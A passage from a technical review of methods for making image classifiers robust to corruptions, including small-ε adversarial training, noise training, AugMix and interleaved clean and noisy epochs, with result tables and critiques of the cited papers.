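### Adversarial training with small perturbations

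Earlier evidence on adversarial training was mixed. Ford and colleagues had reported overall gains from it on CIFAR-10-C, but *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that it can greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially on the fog and contrast corruptions. Kireev and colleagues point out that such comparisons used existing networks, trained with a perturbation size ε that suited tests against attacks rather than corruptions.

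They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with many values of ε. With perturbations limited per coordinate, average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 82.7% at ε = 1/255 but only 73.8% at the usual 8/255, slightly below the 74.6% of ordinary training. Perturbations limited in Euclidean length gave slightly higher accuracy. The next table shows the effect of these perturbations on individual corruptions.

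| Corruption | Ordinary training | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
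| Average over all 15 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

At ε = 0.1, the best value on average, accuracy is higher than with ordinary training on 12 of the 15 corruptions and lower on brightness, fog and contrast. Clean accuracy falls only from 95.1% to 93.6%. This agrees with the findings of Yin and colleagues, because fog and contrast suffer even at ε = 0.01. A small ε limits these losses while keeping most of the gains elsewhere, so the average rises. (Kireev and colleagues write that adversarial training helps in all four groups of corruptions, but by their own figures the weather average falls slightly, from 86.3% to 85.8%.)

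Kireev and colleagues chose ε using the test corruptions. When they chose it using four other corruptions, the best Euclidean ε was the same. The benefit was much smaller on 100 classes of ImageNet, where average accuracy rose from 47.5% to 48.4%.

Training on perturbations of length 0.1 helps against random noise of length 5, even though the noise is 50 times as long. With a flat boundary, as in the earlier example, an input margin of about 0.2 is enough to keep the error rate near 1% under such noise. No comparable calculation applies to fog, because its direction is not random.

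### Why a gradient penalty and plain noise do less well

For very small perturbations, adversarial training and noise training both reduce to a penalty on derivatives. To test whether such a penalty accounts for the gains, Kireev and colleagues penalised the gradient of the loss, with a tuned coefficient. Average accuracy was 78.3%, about 4 points higher than with ordinary training but 5 lower than with adversarial training. The penalty also lowered accuracy on fog to 83.1% and on contrast to 68.1%. The first-order approximation therefore misses much of the benefit, even though the best ε is small.

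Training only on images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.05 gave an average of 80.5%. The network overfitted to that noise level, and its loss was lowest near σ = 0.05 and higher for noisier or cleaner images. Nearly all noise vectors of a given σ have about the same length, so training rarely includes shorter ones. Adversarial training covers all lengths up to ε because it penalises the worst perturbation within that range.

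Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to only half of each batch raised the average accuracy to 85.0%. Accuracy on fog also fell less, to 78.7% instead of 71.5%. Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions and resembles two others, so this average overstates robustness to unfamiliar corruptions.

### More varied training images

The highest average accuracies in both studies came from training on varied image transformations. AutoAugment beat ordinary training on fog, contrast and nearly every other corruption. In experiments by Kireev and colleagues, AugMix, which mixes several chains of transformations, reached 86.6% on CIFAR-10-C, and 88.6% with an added term that rewards consistent predictions. Adding worst-case perturbations of the input and hidden layers raised this to 89.6%. Some of the transformations may resemble the test corruptions, so it is hard to tell how far the gains would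 extend to other corruptions.

Recent work still uses these benchmarks, sometimes with additions. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) also tests on a second set of corruptions, chosen to be more varied, and excludes from its noise training any noise type used in the tests. According to *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026), fine-tuning a network already trained on a very large data set can give substantially more robustness than training from scratch.

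Training on one kind of corruption still gives only narrow gains, even in such networks. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on 10,000 images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. The gains did not carry over to the other family of corruptions, but the fine-tuning did no harm there. All six training sets used blur or noise, so this result does not contradict the losses on fog and contrast.

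### Alternating clean and noisy training

Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, alternate between clean and noisy data instead of mixing them in each batch. In their main experiments, about one epoch in five uses noisy images. Because the sudden change of data can produce very large weight updates, they rescale the gradient in noisy epochs to 0.4 times its average size in the last clean epoch.

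They use either Gaussian or impulse noise and derive a penalty for each. Suppose impulse noise replaces each pixel value xᵢ with probability q, and the new value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average change to the pixel is q(½ − xᵢ), and the average squared change is q(½ − xᵢ + xᵢ²). Substituting these into a second-order expansion of the loss ℓ gives

average loss ≈ ℓ(x) + q(½ − x)·∇ℓ(x) + ½q Σᵢ (½ − xᵢ + xᵢ²)Hᵢᵢ,

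where Hᵢᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to pixel i. Unlike Gaussian noise, impulse noise has a first-order term, because its average change is not zero. Black and white pixels contribute most to this term and mid-grey pixels contribute nothing.

The first-order term measures how fast the loss rises as the image fades towards uniform grey. Wiemann and colleagues call it a Jacobian regularisation because the norm of the loss gradient limits its size. But it is not a penalty on that norm, since it can be negative, and it is zero whenever the gradient is at right angles to the direction of fading, however large the gradient is. They also describe the Gaussian penalty as purely one on curvature, but the earlier expansion showed that the curvature of the loss includes a weighted Jacobian penalty.

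The noise is also too strong for the expansion to be reliable. At q = 0.65, the highest level tested, the typical change to a CIFAR image has length at least 22. The expansion omits products of changes to different pixels, which need not average to zero and far outnumber the terms it keeps.

The experiments do not depend on this derivation. Wiemann and colleagues trained a WideResNet from scratch on CIFAR-100, fine-tuned two pretrained networks on ImageNet, and averaged the results over five runs. They tested on shifted data using ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The table gives error rates.

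| Network and data | Noise | Clean error | Corruption error | ImageNet-R error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | None | 25.7% | 52.6% | – |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian | 24.9% | 47.5% | – |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Impulse | 24.8% | 49.3% | – |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | None | 25.8% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Gaussian | 25.5% | 88.2% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Impulse | 25.1% | 87.3% | 61.8% |
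| Vision transformer, ImageNet | None | 20.1% | 69.5% | 55.9% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Gaussian | 19.5% | 66.1% | 53.8% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Impulse | 20.0% | 67.7% | 54.7% |

Interleaved noise reduces all three kinds of error, though the gains on clean images are small. Gaussian noise lowers the average error on CIFAR-100-C from 47.1% to 43.2% even when the noise corruptions are excluded from the average. AugMix alone does much more than noise, reducing the CIFAR-100-C error to 36.9%. Adding Gaussian noise to AugMix lowers it slightly further, to 35.3%.

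Wiemann and colleagues label their ImageNet-C figures mCE, but the figures match the plain average error rate, without division by AlexNet's errors. Their ResNet-50 baseline is also unusually weak. Its error is already 82.6% at the mildest severity, while the ordinary ResNet-50 of Yin and colleagues had an average error of 49% over 12 of the corruptions. The figures are therefore useful for comparing rows with each other, but not for comparison with other work.

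Noise did not increase the error on fog or contrast in these ImageNet experiments. For the vision transformer, Gaussian noise lowered the error on fog from 70.7% to 67.3% and on contrast from 81.8% to 79.3%. The many clean epochs may explain this, since clean images also reduced the damage on fog in the experiments of Kireev and colleagues. Based on the first-order term, impulse noise should be the most helpful noise for contrast, but for the transformer it helped slightly less than Gaussian noise.

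Training with more noise brings back the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on corrupted ones. On CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise in every other epoch reduced the corruption error to 42.3% but raised the clean error to 28.3%. Noise in every epoch, which left no clean images to train on, made both errors higher, with a clean error of 43.4% and a corruption error of 50.7%.

Wiemann and colleagues attribute the gains on clean images to the noisy epochs, which they think push the weights out of narrow minima of the loss. They did not measure input margins or test worst-case perturbations, so the gains could come from a decision boundary that is farther from the inputs, a boundary with a different shape, or better features.
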